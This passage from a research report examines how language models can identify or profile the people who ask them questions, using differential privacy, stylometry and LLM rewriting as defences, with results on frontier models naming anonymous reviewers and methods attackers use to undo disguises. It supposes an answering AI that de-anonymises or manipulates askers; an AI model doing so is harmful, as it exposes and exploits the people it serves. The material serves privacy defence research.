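It also assumes that $M$ counts everything the answerer can tell apart, including the account, the language setting and the time. If the answerer can see the hour the ward question arrived, the two possible messages become 48, and the limit rises from 1 bit to 5.6. Repeated questions also raise the limit if they can be linked. Three linked questions with two possible messages each allow eight combinations, enough to single out one of the eight staff if the questions reveal, say, ward, shift and grade.

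### What differential privacy promises

Leakage as defined above is an average over messages. Differential privacy limits what any single message can reveal. The idea comes from statistical databases, where, as Alvim, Andrés and colleagues (2011), in *On the relation between Differential Privacy and Quantitative Information Flow*, explain, a randomized query must be about as likely to give a particular answer whether or not the database differs in one individual's data. The local version suits questions better, because each person's data is randomized before anyone else receives it. Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Epsilon*, define it by the condition

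$$\Pr[R(x) = y] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[R(x') = y]$$

for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$ and every output $y$, where $R$ is the randomizing procedure. For text, $x$ and $x'$ are any two questions and $R$ is a sanitizer that makes some of its choices at random. Whatever text the answerer receives, every other question must have had a comparable chance of producing it. A smaller $\varepsilon$ (epsilon) means that the chances are closer together.

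The parameter $\varepsilon$ guarantees that no message can multiply the attacker's chance of a correct guess by more than $e^{\varepsilon}$, whatever the attacker already knew. *Explaining ϵ in local differential privacy* (2022) therefore interprets $\varepsilon$ as a measure of worst-case leakage. The chance can rise at most 2.7-fold with $\varepsilon = 1$, but 22,000-fold with $\varepsilon = 10$. At that level, a sanitizer could be differentially private and still let an attacker identify everyone in a town of 20,000 people.

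Two sanitizers with the same $\varepsilon$ can also leak different amounts on average. Suppose one labels each question from the eight staff with the right ward three times in four and the wrong ward otherwise. The two probabilities differ by a factor of 3, so $\varepsilon = \ln 3$, or about 1.1, and the attacker's best guess at the asker's name is right 19% of the time. Another sanitizer attaches the asker's own name with probability 3/10 and each of the other seven names with probability 1/10. Its $\varepsilon$ is the same, but the attacker's best guess is right 30% of the time. Gonze and colleagues found such differences among widely used methods, and argue that $\varepsilon$ alone is a poor basis for comparing them.

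The opposite mismatch occurs in the original ward rewrite, which leaks only one bit but has no finite $\varepsilon$, because a nurse on one ward can never produce the other ward's message. *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow* (2010) notes that measures of average leakage can approach zero while $\varepsilon$ goes to infinity.

A strong guarantee for whole questions would often leave the answerer unable to tell what the asker wants to know. If $\varepsilon$ is small, a question about blood thinners must be almost as likely as one about car insurance to produce any given text. Companies such as Google and Apple use local differential privacy to collect statistics from large numbers of devices, where the random errors largely cancel out, but the errors in a single question don't. A sanitizer could instead randomize each word separately, but the factors multiply, so $\varepsilon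 = 1$ per word gives a guarantee of only $\varepsilon = 30$ for a 30-word message. Randomizing only the personal details and keeping the clinical problem intact seems more practical, but then the guarantee doesn't cover what the problem itself reveals.

### Testing against a real attacker

The formula for $V$ assumes an attacker that makes the best use of every message. Nobody can calculate $V$ for free text, because that requires knowing how likely each asker is to write each possible message. Sampling doesn't solve this either. Issa and colleagues prove that the number of samples needed to estimate maximal leakage grows without limit as the rarest input becomes rarer. Testers therefore run a particular model on stripped questions and count its successes, which shows only that an attacker can do at least that well.

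The result depends heavily on which model the tester uses. When Desai and colleagues tested models on the ICML reviews, Fable 5.2 named more than half of the reviewers, Claude Opus 5.5 named 48.8%, and Gemini 4 Argon named 37.7%. A tester with only DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the weakest model in the study, might have concluded that about 95% of the reviews were safe. Fable 5.2 came out less than two months after Opus 5.5, so even a test against the best available model can go out of date quickly. Díaz and colleagues warned in 2002 that a measurement of anonymity stops being valid when the assumed attack changes.

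Even a strong model can underestimate leakage if it doesn't account for what the sanitizer did. Suppose a sanitizer swaps the names of the two wards in every question. A fixed attacker, which reads the names as written, gets the ward wrong every time. This is worse than guessing, so the sanitizer looks better than one that removes the ward entirely. An adaptive attacker accounts for the swap and gets the ward right every time. The question still leaks one bit, as it did before, because swapping the names destroys no information.

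Issa and colleagues give a subtler example, adapted here to traits. Suppose a profile consists of ten yes-or-no traits, each equally likely to be yes or no, and a sanitizer tosses a coin to decide whether to leave the profile alone or reverse all ten. An attacker that takes the result at face value gets half the traits right on average, no better than chance. But an attacker that knows the method can narrow 1,024 possible profiles down to two, so the sanitizer has leaked 9 of the 10 bits. If that attacker learns just one trait from another source, it can work out the whole profile.

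Real sanitizers are rarely this crude, but a rewriting model leaves consistent patterns that an attacker can learn. A fairer test lets the attacker practise beforehand on the sanitizer itself, or on a large set of questions before and after rewriting. Holding up against such an attacker is much better evidence that the sanitizer works, though a cleverer attacker might still succeed.

### Who is left exposed

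A low average can hide a few people with no protection. The example of the eight staff shows this if we compare the ward rewrite with one that removes the ward but leaves a phrase only the pharmacist would use.

| What the rewrite reveals | Average chance of naming the asker | Leakage | Average entropy remaining | Chance of naming the pharmacist when the pharmacist asks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which of two wards | 1 in 4 | 1 bit | 2 bits | 1 in 4 |
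| Whether the asker is the pharmacist | 1 in 4 | 1 bit | 2.46 bits | Certain |

Both rewrites leak one bit. The one that always identifies the pharmacist even looks safer by average entropy, because it hides each of the seven nurses among seven people. The limit on $M$ messages doesn't prevent this, because it also applies to an average. Issa and colleagues build the same tolerance into their measure, assuming that a designer will accept complete exposure if it is rare enough. That may be reasonable for a system that leaks at random, but it is much less reasonable when the same person is exposed every time, as happens to someone with a rare job.

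Desai and colleagues' results show that exposure can vary widely between groups. Fable 5.2 averaged 31% on Reddit comments, but its rate was 79% in a forum for C++ programmers and 13% in one for questions about anthropology. The model named 26% of the 860 users at least once. A test of a sanitizer should therefore count how many askers the attacker names with high confidence, since those guesses are usually right. It should also break the count down by group, because good results for a thousand nurses can hide the exposure of one pharmacist on an island.

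## Disguising writing style

Adversarial stylometry means changing a text's style, but not its meaning, so that style analysis, or stylometry, fails to identify the author. Historians have used stylometry to help attribute the disputed Federalist Papers, and courts in Britain and the United States have admitted it as evidence. Analysts normally assume that authors made no attempt to hide. *Adversarial Stylometry* (Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt, 2012) tested how stylometry performs when authors try to disguise their style.

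*The Case for Being Average* (2017) requires a disguise to be safe (analysis does not reveal the author), sound (the meaning stays the same) and sensible (nobody suspects a disguise). Researchers usually measure safety with a stylometric classifier, a program that learns to recognise authors from samples of their writing. Some classifiers pick the author of an unsigned text from a list of candidates, while others decide whether a particular person wrote it.

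### What a style classifier measures

The strongest classifier that Brennan and colleagues used against disguised writing relies on 557 features. Of these, 403 are the frequencies of function words, such as "the", "and" and "or". The rest include the frequencies of letters, common letter combinations, parts of speech and punctuation marks, along with average word length and the richness of the vocabulary. Another of their classifiers is based on choices between synonyms. A word like "verdant" reveals more about the writer than a word with no synonyms, because the writer had alternatives. Newer classifiers use neural networks that learn their own features, which makes it harder to tell whether they rely on style or subject.

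Such features suit long texts. In the pharmacist's 30 words, nearly all of the 403 function words have a frequency of zero. A classifier that uses these features would detect the doubled question mark, but it would count "wee" and "daft" mainly as a few more letters, because they are not function words. A language model would recognise them as dialect at once. These classifiers can therefore miss the aspects of style that are most obvious to a reader.

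### Five disguises for one question

The table shows what the pharmacist's question might look like after each of the main techniques.

| Technique | Possible result |
|---|---|
| Deliberate plainness | "I am the only night pharmacist at a small island hospital. My boss says we can skip kidney dosing of blood thinners for people over 80. Am I wrong to object?" |
| Imitation of a novelist | "The pharmacist works nights alone in the small hospital on the island. The boss says skip the kidney dosing of the blood thinners for them past eighty. Is it foolish to stand against the boss." |
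| Round-trip translation | "Hello, I am the only night pharmacist in a small island hospital. My boss thinks we can omit the kidney administration of blood thinners for over 80s. Am I stupid to push back?" |
| Rule-based substitution | "Hiya, I am the only night pharmacist at a wee island infirmary. My boss reckons we can skip kidney dosing of blood thinners for over-80s. Am I silly to push back?" |
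| Rewriting by a language model | "I work as the sole overnight pharmacist at a small island hospital. My manager believes we can omit renal dose adjustment of anticoagulants in patients over 80. Would it be unreasonable to object?" |

Many people write more plainly when they try to hide their style without instructions. Participants in Brennan and colleagues' study described "dumbing down" their writing with shorter sentences and less descriptive words, and measurements of their texts confirmed this. Imitating someone else's style goes further, because it points the analysis at another person. This imitation could backfire with an AI that tailors its answers, because a pharmacist who writes like a worried patient may get an answer meant for patients.

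Round-trip translation translates the text into one or more other languages and then back into English. It requires no skill, but it can distort technical phrases, as with "kidney administration" in the table.

Rule-based tools apply fixed edits. *A Girl Has A Name* (Mahmood, Shafiq and Srinivasan, 2020) describes one that expands every contraction if the text has more contractions than expanded forms, and otherwise contracts the expanded forms. It also deletes some asides and swaps words for synonyms. The tool from *The Case for Being Average* measures properties such as sentence length and the amount of punctuation, then splits or merges sentences and changes punctuation to bring the text closer to the average for a large collection. Mutant-X, a more elaborate program, searches for the word changes that most reduce a particular classifier's chance of identifying the author. A language model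 can restructure whole sentences given only an instruction to rewrite the text in a different style.

### When people disguise their own writing

Brennan and colleagues recruited 45 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each submitted at least 6,500 words of formal writing they had produced before the study. They then wrote about 500 words describing their neighbourhood while trying to hide their style, with no advice on how to do it. They also read an extract from Cormac McCarthy's novel *The Road* and wrote a second passage narrating their own day in his style. The whole task took about an hour.

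Brennan and colleagues trained three classifiers on the older writing and used them to identify who wrote the new passages, testing 1,000 random groups of candidates at each size from 5 to 40. When people tried to hide their style, two classifiers did about as well as random guessing and the third only somewhat better. When people imitated McCarthy, a classifier attributed up to 67% of the passages to him. Machine translation, tested on a smaller group of writers, typically reduced accuracy only from about 65% to 50%, and the researchers judged it ineffective.

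In *Reproduction and Replication of an Adversarial Stylometry Experiment*, Wang, Juola and Riddell (2026) first reran the analysis on the original texts and got much the same results. They then repeated the experiment with new writers and added a control group, the lack of which had been a serious flaw in the original study. That study had compared the disguised passages with the participants' older writing. One person's older texts often share a subject, which helps a classifier match them, but everyone's new passage was about a neighbourhood or a day. Some of the drop in accuracy therefore came from the change of subject.

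In the new experiment, everyone wrote about their neighbourhood. The researchers randomly assigned participants to hide their style, imitate McCarthy or receive no instructions about style. They also ran the undisguised essays through Google Translate. The table shows how often a classifier with the same kind of features picked the right author from ten candidates. The last column applies the leakage formula to these results, assuming the ten candidates are equally likely.

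| Disguise | Right author picked | Leakage to this classifier |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.6% | 1.9 bits |
| Trying to write differently | 14.0% | 0.5 bits |
| Imitating McCarthy | 21.5% | 1.1 bits |
| Translation through Japanese | 23.6% | 1.2 bits |
| Translation through German | 26.5% | 1.4 bits |
| Translation through German, then Japanese | 28.9% | 1.5 bits |

Wang and colleagues also found that untrained people can make themselves much harder to recognise, but the effect was smaller because the classifier was wrong about most people who hadn't tried to hide. Imitation, previously the stronger of the two manual methods, was now the weaker. They suggest this may be because writers differ in skill, or because McCarthy's style suits a narrative better than a description of a neighbourhood. Their groups were small, with 21 people in the control group, 27 hiding and 17 imitating.

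Translation looks more promising than it did in 2012, perhaps because Google has since switched to neural translation. But one writer's misspelling "optomistic" survived translation into German and back, so a habitual error could still link a person's texts. Translation also removed the store from another writer's description of walking to a grocery store. Wang and colleagues warn that an online translator receives the original text, and that a person at serious risk should use only offline tools.

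### What language models can hide

A person with several questions a day is unlikely to disguise each one by hand, and recent work has mostly used language models to do it. In *Masks and Mimicry*, Alperin, Leekha and colleagues (2025) tested this approach against one verification model, BigBird, which predicts whether the same person wrote two texts. They rewrote one text in each pair and counted how often a correct "same author" prediction changed to "different authors". With its best prompts, Mistral, a small open model, succeeded on 92% of pairs made from celebrities' tweets and 83% of pairs of fan fiction.

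A plain instruction to paraphrase flipped 90% of the tweet pairs but only 23% of the fan fiction pairs. In a separate test on fan fiction, partial rewriting had little effect until it covered 50% to 60% of the text, so replacing a few dialect words would probably not have fooled BigBird. The most successful fan fiction prompt also lost some meaning. In one story, a blinding light makes the villain Voldemort and his followers vanish, but the rewrite mentions only "the enemy's demise". A similar omission in a drug question could remove the patients' age.

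Protection also varies widely between writers. In *Personalized Author Obfuscation with Large Language Models*, Shokri, Levitan and Levitan (2025) trained separate classifiers for 25 reviewers and bloggers, then had GPT-4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B paraphrase their texts. They measured recognition with F1, a score with a maximum of 1 that falls when a classifier misses an author's texts or wrongly attributes someone else's to that author. For their strongest classifiers, average F1 fell from 0.94 to 0.63 after GPT-4's rewriting and to 0.50 after Llama's. But with Llama, F1 fell from 0.99 to 0.00 for one film reviewer and only from 0.98 to 0.84 for another. A third reviewer's F1 was 0.98 after GPT-4's rewriting, almost as high as before.

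Shokri and colleagues tried to help the exposed authors by finding each one's most identifying feature and telling the model to change it, for example by using more double quotation marks. This improved several averages slightly, but the film reviewer's score, which GPT-4 had left at 0.98, rose to 1.00.

The blog posts in that study averaged only 40 words, which makes them the closest match here to a typical question. They were also the hardest to disguise. GPT-4 lowered the classifiers' F1 from 0.92 to 0.81, and Llama lowered it to 0.61. The classifiers had an easy task, though, with only five bloggers to tell apart and hundreds or thousands of posts by each to learn from. Few people give an answerer that much labelled material, so the result shows that a short text can be recognisable, but not that a stranger's first question would be.

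Larger models are not necessarily better at disguising writing style. *Defending Against Authorship Attribution Attacks with Large Language Models* (2025), an Indiana University dissertation, found that open models with 8 to 9 billion parameters consistently beat far larger closed ones. Simply instructing a model to "write differently" brought classifiers' accuracy close to chance while keeping the meaning, and adding personas or examples often made the disguise worse. The result is useful for a sanitizer because a hospital could run a model this small on its own computers. Shokri and colleagues did not measure how well their rewrites kept the meaning, so Llama's advantage in their study may have come partly from losing more of it.

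A language model can also check who wrote a text. Nguyen, Hu and Le (2025), in *Unraveling Interwoven Roles of Large Language Models in Authorship Privacy*, used OpenAI's o3-mini to verify the authorship of presidential speeches, essays and posts on the question site Quora. It was right 89% of the time on undisguised text. When it had to match originals with versions that various models had disguised, its accuracy fell to between 51%, which is close to chance, and 76%. A model imitating the original author could restore some of the style, though less with each further round of disguise.

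In *I Am No One* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026), a model summarises a person's typical sentence length, vocabulary, tone and punctuation from five writing samples, then rewrites each text to suppress those habits. F1 fell from 0.66 to 0.26 for ten bloggers and from 0.77 to 0.21 for nine people who write Google reviews. Plain paraphrasing by the same model lowered F1 to 0.37 and 0.29. The method requires the sanitizer to keep samples of each asker's writing, which creates a new collection of sensitive data.

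### Randomness that destroys the question

Khan and colleagues compared their method with differentially private rewriting, in which a language model chooses words with enough randomness to meet a formal privacy guarantee. With $\varepsilon = 25$, the strictest setting they tried, F1 for the bloggers fell to 0.07, but the text was nearly gibberish. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the words, rose from 41 to about 8,770. With $\varepsilon = 100$, the text was more readable, though still far from natural, but F1 went back up to 0.58. No setting they tried gave both readable text and good protection.

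The formal guarantee also gave almost no protection at these settings, since even $\varepsilon = 25$ allows an attacker's chance of a correct guess to rise about 72-billion-fold. Any protection the bloggers had came from the damage to the text. In one example at $\varepsilon = 100$, a blog post discussed an article, continued an earlier argument and asked readers for design ideas, but only a sentence about the designs remained. The pharmacist's question could lose the dispute, the patients' ages or the drug in the same way, and the answerer could not tell that anything was missing.

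Khan and colleagues' own method kept much more, but it sometimes changed the meaning. For example, an article on "human stupidity" became one about "human behavior patterns". Such a change hardly matters in a blog post, but changing "skip kidney dosing" to "adjust kidney dosing" would turn a dangerous proposal into a routine one.

### Attackers who expect a disguise

It may be possible to tell that a text has been disguised without being able to identify its author. Mahmood and colleagues found that three automatic tools made texts less smooth by substituting words that were less likely in context. They used the language models BERT and GPT-2 to measure how likely each word was, and trained detectors on these measurements that identified disguised texts with an average F1 of 0.87. Rewriting by a modern language model avoids the clumsy substitutions but leaves other traces. In Nguyen and colleagues'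 tests, a commercial detector of AI-written text consistently gave disguised texts low scores for human likeness.

Having a disguise detected matters much less to someone asking an AI a question than to a literary forger, provided that many people use the same sanitizer. The answerer learns which tool rewrote the question, but the anonymity set still includes everyone who uses that tool. If only one pharmacist in a hospital uses it, the disguise identifies them. Manual disguise is riskier because people tend to fall into a particular style when they try to hide, as Mahmood and colleagues note from earlier research. Someone who always hides in the same way could make their questions easier to link.

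Detection also lets an attacker choose a classifier trained on text disguised the same way, which is a more serious threat. Zhai, Rusert and colleagues (2022) tested this in *A Girl Has A Name, And It's ... Adversarial Authorship Attribution for Deobfuscation*, using 1,500 posts by 15 bloggers. Their classifier named the right author for 76.7% of the original posts, but for an average of only 47.5% after a rule-based tool or Mutant-X had disguised them. Retraining it on posts disguised by both tools raised accuracy to 66.4%, recovering about two-thirds of the loss. When the attacker knew the tool was Mutant-X and trained only on its output, accuracy reached 75.7%, almost as high as on the original posts.

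Retraining can only recover information that is still in the text, so the best defense is a more thorough rewrite. Word substitution leaves much of each sentence's structure in place, while a language model can replace it. When Khan and colleagues let an attacker retrain on rewritten Google reviews, the attacker's F1 rose from 0.21 to 0.35, compared with 0.77 on the originals, so retraining recovered about a quarter of the F1 lost to rewriting. Full rewriting seems to hold up better than substitution, though the comparison is rough because the two studies used different texts and scores. The retrained classifier still scored well above chance with nine candidates.

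### What a perfect disguise leaves behind

All five versions of the pharmacist's question still contain the job, the night shift, the island, the quarrel with the boss and the self-doubt. These details are content signal, which a style disguise is meant to leave in place. A low score from a style classifier therefore doesn't reflect most of what an answerer could use against the pharmacist.

Content influences even the classifiers. Wang and colleagues' control group showed how much a shared subject can help a classifier match one person's texts. Khan and colleagues noticed that a prompt that distorted informative words more also hid the bloggers slightly better, and they suspected that their classifier was using leftover content. Some of the success credited to disguising style may therefore come from lost meaning.

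The tests also place limits on the attacker that an answerer can ignore. Nguyen and colleagues told their models to focus on writing style rather than topic, which is sensible when measuring a style disguise. A manipulative answerer would use both, along with everything it knows about the world. A style classifier might do no better than chance on the plain version of the pharmacist's question, but a model with web search could still search for the job and the island.

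## Having a trusted model rephrase the question

A trusted model can change a question's content as well as its wording, so it can remove signal that disguising the style would leave in place. How much it removes depends on its instructions. In most experiments, researchers told the model to keep the meaning, and rewriting removed much of the style signal but very little of the content signal.

### From asker to answerer

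The sanitizer usually runs on a machine that the asker or their employer controls. *LLM-Redactor* (2026) evaluates eight ways for software developers to protect the requests they send to cloud models. It treats the developer's laptop and a small model running on it as trusted, and the company behind the cloud model as curious but not malicious. A hospital could use the same arrangement, with the pharmacist typing to a local model and only that model contacting the answerer.

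The sanitizer receives the question with everything attached to it, such as the pharmacist's login, and withholds the attachments from the answerer. It therefore has access to more information about the asker than the answerer should have.

Next, the sanitizer looks for identifying signals. The method in *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* has a model play the attacker and explain, step by step, which parts of the text led to its guess about an attribute. It also extracts the individual words that give the attribute away. A search for names and addresses would find nothing in the pharmacist's message, but the model might pick out "only" and "night", and the sanitizer could then edit those parts.

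In the third step, the sanitizer rewrites the question, either by editing the original sentences or by writing new ones from a summary. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Authorship Attribution Risk in Student Texts Through Style-Conditioned Rewriting*, used the second approach on posts from student discussion forums, which are closer to chatbot questions than peer reviews are. One model reduces each post to bullet points that keep the content but not the style. Another extracts the post's structure as a template with blanks for the academic content. A third model then writes five new versions, each guided by posts from a different group of students. After adding some random noise, the program picks the version closest in style to the average of the five. This limits how much any one student's habits can shape the result. Li and colleagues don't claim differential privacy, and their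 method doesn't remove names or other identifying details.

The sanitizer then checks the rewrite for remaining signals and changes in meaning. In adversarial anonymization, one model edits the text, another tries to infer the author's attributes from the result, and the two take turns. *GRASP* (2026) describes how to train a single small model to edit the text, try to infer the attributes, and check meaning and readability, so the text never has to leave the asker's machine.

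Finally the sanitizer sends the question, ideally in a fresh session under an account that many people share. Rephrasing can't hide when requests arrive, how many there are or which model the asker chose, and *LLM-Redactor* explicitly leaves all of these unprotected. Deleting the hospital's name from the text also doesn't hide it from the answerer's owner if billing records identify the hospital. The sanitizer also has to consider earlier questions, because two rewrites that are harmless alone could reveal something in combination. *Ask Without Telling* (2026) assumes that the cloud model may store everything it receives during a consultation and analyse it together.

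*PrivScope* (2026) reports that the simpler approach, giving a local model one instruction such as "remove anything personal" and sending its output, is brittle. In tests with five small models, the results depended heavily on the model's tendencies, because a single rewrite had to determine what to hide, what to keep and how much detail to include. PrivScope instead splits the request into pieces, scores how much the cloud model needs each one, and makes pieces more general where it can.

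### Three depths of rewriting

The same pipeline can make light or drastic changes. The table shows the pharmacist's question at three depths.

| Depth | Possible result | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Grammar correction | "Hi, I'm the only night pharmacist at a wee island hospital. My boss reckons we can skip kidney dosing of blood thinners for over-80s. Am I daft to push back?" | Dialect, job, shift, isolation, island, dispute, self-doubt |
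| Neutral rewording | "I am the sole night pharmacist at a small island hospital. My manager believes we can omit kidney-based dose adjustment of anticoagulants in patients over 80. Would I be wrong to object?" | Job, shift, isolation, island, dispute, self-doubt |
| Removal of every fact the answer does not need | "Is it safe to omit kidney-based dose adjustment of anticoagulants in patients over 80? If not, how should a health professional object to such a proposal?" | A probable job in health care, contact with elderly patients, a hint of a dispute |

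Grammar correction removes "Hiya" and the second question mark, and almost nothing else. It could still help disguise someone whose spelling mistakes are distinctive.

Neutral rewording removes most of the style signal without needing samples of the asker's writing. When Khan and colleagues told their model to write neutrally, without a profile of the writer's habits, the classifier's F1 was 0.24 for the bloggers and 0.23 for the Google reviewers, about the same as with the profiles. On the short reviews, the neutral rewrites were also closer in meaning to the originals than the profile-based ones. A hospital could therefore get most of this protection without keeping a file on how each employee writes.

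But neutral rewording keeps the job, the island and the self-doubt. Li and colleagues wanted rewritten student posts to remain useful for research on teaching. In one test, a program estimated how confused a student was about as well from the rewritten posts as from the originals. That helps education researchers, but it also means that a rewrite can make an asker harder to identify and still reveal confusion, which a manipulator could exploit.

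Only the third version hides the island, the night shift and the self-doubt. It still asks how to object, which the bare clinical question did not. To write it, the sanitizer has to determine what the question must include to get a useful answer, which is harder than rewording a sentence. It also has to check for information lost by accident. Removing the dialect removes the only clue to the country, so a good sanitizer might add "in the UK".

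### What rewriting does to a frontier model's guesses

Desai and colleagues tested whether neutral rewording keeps frontier models from identifying a text's author. They had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite each text twice and told it to make the author's style less identifiable while preserving content and meaning. Claude Opus 5.5 and Argon then tried to name the authors from memory. The table shows the results for Opus 5.5, averaged over the two rewrites.

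| Texts | Named before rewriting | Named after rewriting | Share of accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private peer reviews | 41.2% | 15.6% | 38% |
| Reddit comments | 16.8% | 10.4% | 62% |
| Public peer reviews | 20.8% | 14.8% | 71% |
| Stories | 20.1% | 16.3% | 81% |
| Papers | 34.7% | 31.4% | 90% |

Argon's accuracy also fell on every kind of text. For example, it fell from 40.7% to 14.9% on private reviews and from 10.0% to 6.9% on Reddit comments.

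A rewrite that keeps the subject of a text may hide reviewers better than authors, because researchers choose the subject of their own papers but not of the papers they review. Another test in the same study supports this. Opus 5.5 saw only the title and abstract of each of 34 recent papers and was asked to name two people who work on the problem. At least one of them was an author for 53% of the papers, compared with 76% when the model read the full text and was asked who wrote it. When it saw only the title and abstract of a paper under review, it named the reviewer 2% of the time, compared with 28% when it read the review.

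The study didn't cover questions, but some probably behave like reviews and others like papers. A student asking about a set text is writing on a subject that a teacher chose and hundreds of classmates share. The pharmacist's question comes from the pharmacist's own work, and a faithful rewrite would keep most of what makes it unusual.

Fame also affects how well rewriting hides an author. Of the 34 stories by authors whom Opus 5.5 rated as very familiar, it named the author of 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. But rewriting can still hide familiar authors. The model was also familiar with all six writers of the private reviews, and rewriting hid them better than any other group.

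These results probably make rewriting look somewhat better than it would be in practice. Argon is a frontier model, and a hospital's local model might rewrite less well. This test also left out Claude Fable 5.2, which named nearly twice as many Reddit users as Opus 5.5 in the main experiment. The attacking models received the same prompt as before, with no mention that another model had rewritten the text.

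### Reviews that an AI appears to have written

Another result from the same study seems far more encouraging. Pangram 4.1, a commercial detector of AI-written text, labelled 770 of the 1,559 public reviews as AI-written, and the models named the reviewer for only 1% to 4% of these. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5% of them, compared with 23.8% of the reviews labelled as mixed and 45.4% of those labelled as human. Askers who write their questions through an AI might be similarly hard to name.

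The controlled test doesn't support that reading. When Argon rewrote public reviews that Pangram had not labelled as AI-written, Opus 5.5's accuracy fell only from 35.8% to about 25%. Something other than rewording must account for much of the larger gap.

One possible explanation is that many of the AI-labelled reviews contain few of the reviewer's own ideas. If a reviewer gave the paper to a chatbot and submitted its output, the review would have no human author for a model to recognize. A sanitized question still contains a real person's problem. Pangram's label describes only the prose, so it can't distinguish text a chatbot came up with from a person's ideas that a chatbot rephrased. The AI-labelled papers fit this explanation, since researchers presumably still chose the topic and did the work, and Fable 5.2 named an author for 13% of them, although there were only 30.

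The prompt is another confound because it asked for a human author, which left no good answer for a model that classified the text as AI-written. In a follow-up, about half of Fable 5.2's replies that named nobody described the review as AI-written or AI-assisted. But with the study's main prompt, the model gave a human name for 442 of 500 public reviews, so declining to answer explains only part of the gap. Reviewers who rely on AI may also tend to be people the models would identify less often anyway. The 1% to 4% figure is therefore weak evidence of how well a sanitizer would hide an asker.

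### Measuring style and content separately

A fall in accuracy doesn't show which signal the attacker lost. In *ECHO*, Wang and Luo (2026) measured style and content separately. They took 298 signed reviews from F1000, a publishing platform with open peer review, and removed the names and other direct identifiers. They then tried to link each review to a paper the reviewer had written, among a median of 414 candidates in the same broad research area.

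The attack compares the review with each candidate's title and abstract and the authors' published reply to their own reviewers. Content scores measure shared subjects and terminology. Style scores measure habits such as punctuation and function words, partly using copies of the texts in which placeholders replace every noun, adjective and number. A statistical model combines the scores into a ranking, then the language model GPT-6 Luna rereads and reorders the top 20.

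GPT-6 Luna also rewrote the reviews. The light version corrected grammar and improved clarity while keeping the wording and sentence order. The heavy version used neutral, formal academic English but kept every point in the same order. The two versions closely match the first two depths of rephrasing for the pharmacist's question.

Wang and Luo express the information from style or content, for each review, as

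$$I = \log_2 N + \log_2 P(c^*),$$

where $N$ is the number of candidates and $P(c^*)$ is the probability that the attack gives to the right paper, using that channel alone. An attack that spreads its probability evenly scores 0 bits, and each extra bit means twice as much probability on the right paper.

| Review | Content information | Style information | Right paper ranked first | Right paper in top ten |
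|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.12 bits | 0.43 bits | 34.6% | 63.4% |
| Light rewrite | 1.12 bits | 0.37 bits | 22.1% | 56.7% |
| Heavy rewrite | 1.09 bits | 0.17 bits | 20.5% | 49.7% |
| Random ranking | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.5% | 5.3% |

Heavy rewriting removed about 60% of the style information and 3% of the content information. The attack still put the right paper in the top ten about half the time, more than nine times as often as chance.

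The bits in the table also understate what the attacker gains from a single guess, because they are an average, and the reviews on which the attack does badly pull it down heavily. The leakage formula used for the eight hospital staff compares the chance of a correct guess with and without the text. By that formula, the leak falls only from about 6.1 bits to 5.4.

The light rewrite removed hardly any style information by this measure, yet it caused most of the fall in first-place rankings. The bits are calculated from the statistical scores, so they don't capture the cues the language model uses. GPT-6 Luna may have relied on small errors that grammar correction removes. If so, even a spelling check would help against some attackers.

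Wang and Luo did not adapt the attack to rewritten text, but their figures suggest that adapting it would help. On the original reviews, a version that used only content evidence ranked the right paper in the top ten 59.4% of the time. On heavily rewritten reviews, the full attack did so only 49.7% of the time, even though nearly all the content information was still there, probably because it gave weight to style scores that had become misleading. An attacker who knew about the rewriting could ignore style and might recover most of the lost accuracy. A stronger model would also help. With GPT-6 Astra in place of Luna, the attack ranked the right paper first for 56.4% of the original reviews.

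Attackers could also try to undo the rewrite. *Are Paraphrases Generated by Large Language Models Invertible?* (2024) trained models to reconstruct a text from its paraphrase, sometimes guided by samples of the author's other writing. The models recovered significant portions of machine-written texts, but human writing was harder to recover because its style varies so much. This is mildly reassuring for style, but a faithful paraphrase preserves the content, so an attacker doesn't need to reconstruct it.

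The reviews in these experiments are much longer than most questions, and the attack had a suitable text to compare them with. A single question gives an answerer less text to analyze and less to compare it with. But an answerer that keeps old questions could compare each new one with them, and recurring subjects such as ferries, night rotas and anticoagulants would survive any rewrite that preserves content.

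### Blocking one particular inference

An asker may care less about being named than about revealing a job, an age or a home town. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) tested whether people can rewrite a text to prevent such details from being inferred. PII stands for personally identifiable information, such as names and phone numbers. They showed each of 240 American adults four short, synthetic online comments from a set of 32. Each comment let a language model infer one attribute of its supposed author.

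People often failed to notice what a comment revealed. When a comment revealed an occupation, only 21% of responses rated occupation as inferable, below the 40% expected from random answers. For location, 67% did. Someone who edits a question by hand may therefore remove their location but leave clues to their occupation.

The researchers then revealed the attribute and asked each person to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. They gave ChatGPT the same task. They also ran Rescriber, a tool that finds personal information in prompts and replaces it with a placeholder or a more general phrase.

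| Who or what rewrote the comment | Inference blocked |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% |
| Participants | 28% |
| Rescriber, with placeholders | 24% |
| Rescriber, with more general phrases | 12% |

Rescriber's figures cover only the 78% of comments in which it found any personal information. If the rest count as failures, its rates fall to about 19% and 9%. The comparison is a little unfair, because Rescriber is meant to remove explicit details, not to prevent inference.

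ChatGPT failed half the time even though it was told which attribute to hide. A sanitizer usually isn't told what the answerer will try to infer, so its task is harder. But ChatGPT had one attempt with a simple prompt in 2025. A current model that checks its rewrites against a simulated attacker would probably do considerably better.

Rephrasing can fail when it leaves identifying details in place. In one comment, a taxi driver says that people showed more respect for "driving them around" after the driver turned 30. A participant changed this to giving people rides, and the model could still infer the job. ChatGPT's version mentioned only "interacting with them", and the model could no longer infer it. In another comment, about a ghost in Munich's Residenz palace, ChatGPT replaced the name with "a famous palace" but kept the executed monarch and the ornate halls. Few palaces fit that description,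 so the model still inferred Munich. A participant prevented this by changing the palace to a local ghost story spot and the monarch to a man. A sanitizer that changes "island hospital" to "remote hospital" may achieve little if it leaves "the only night pharmacist".

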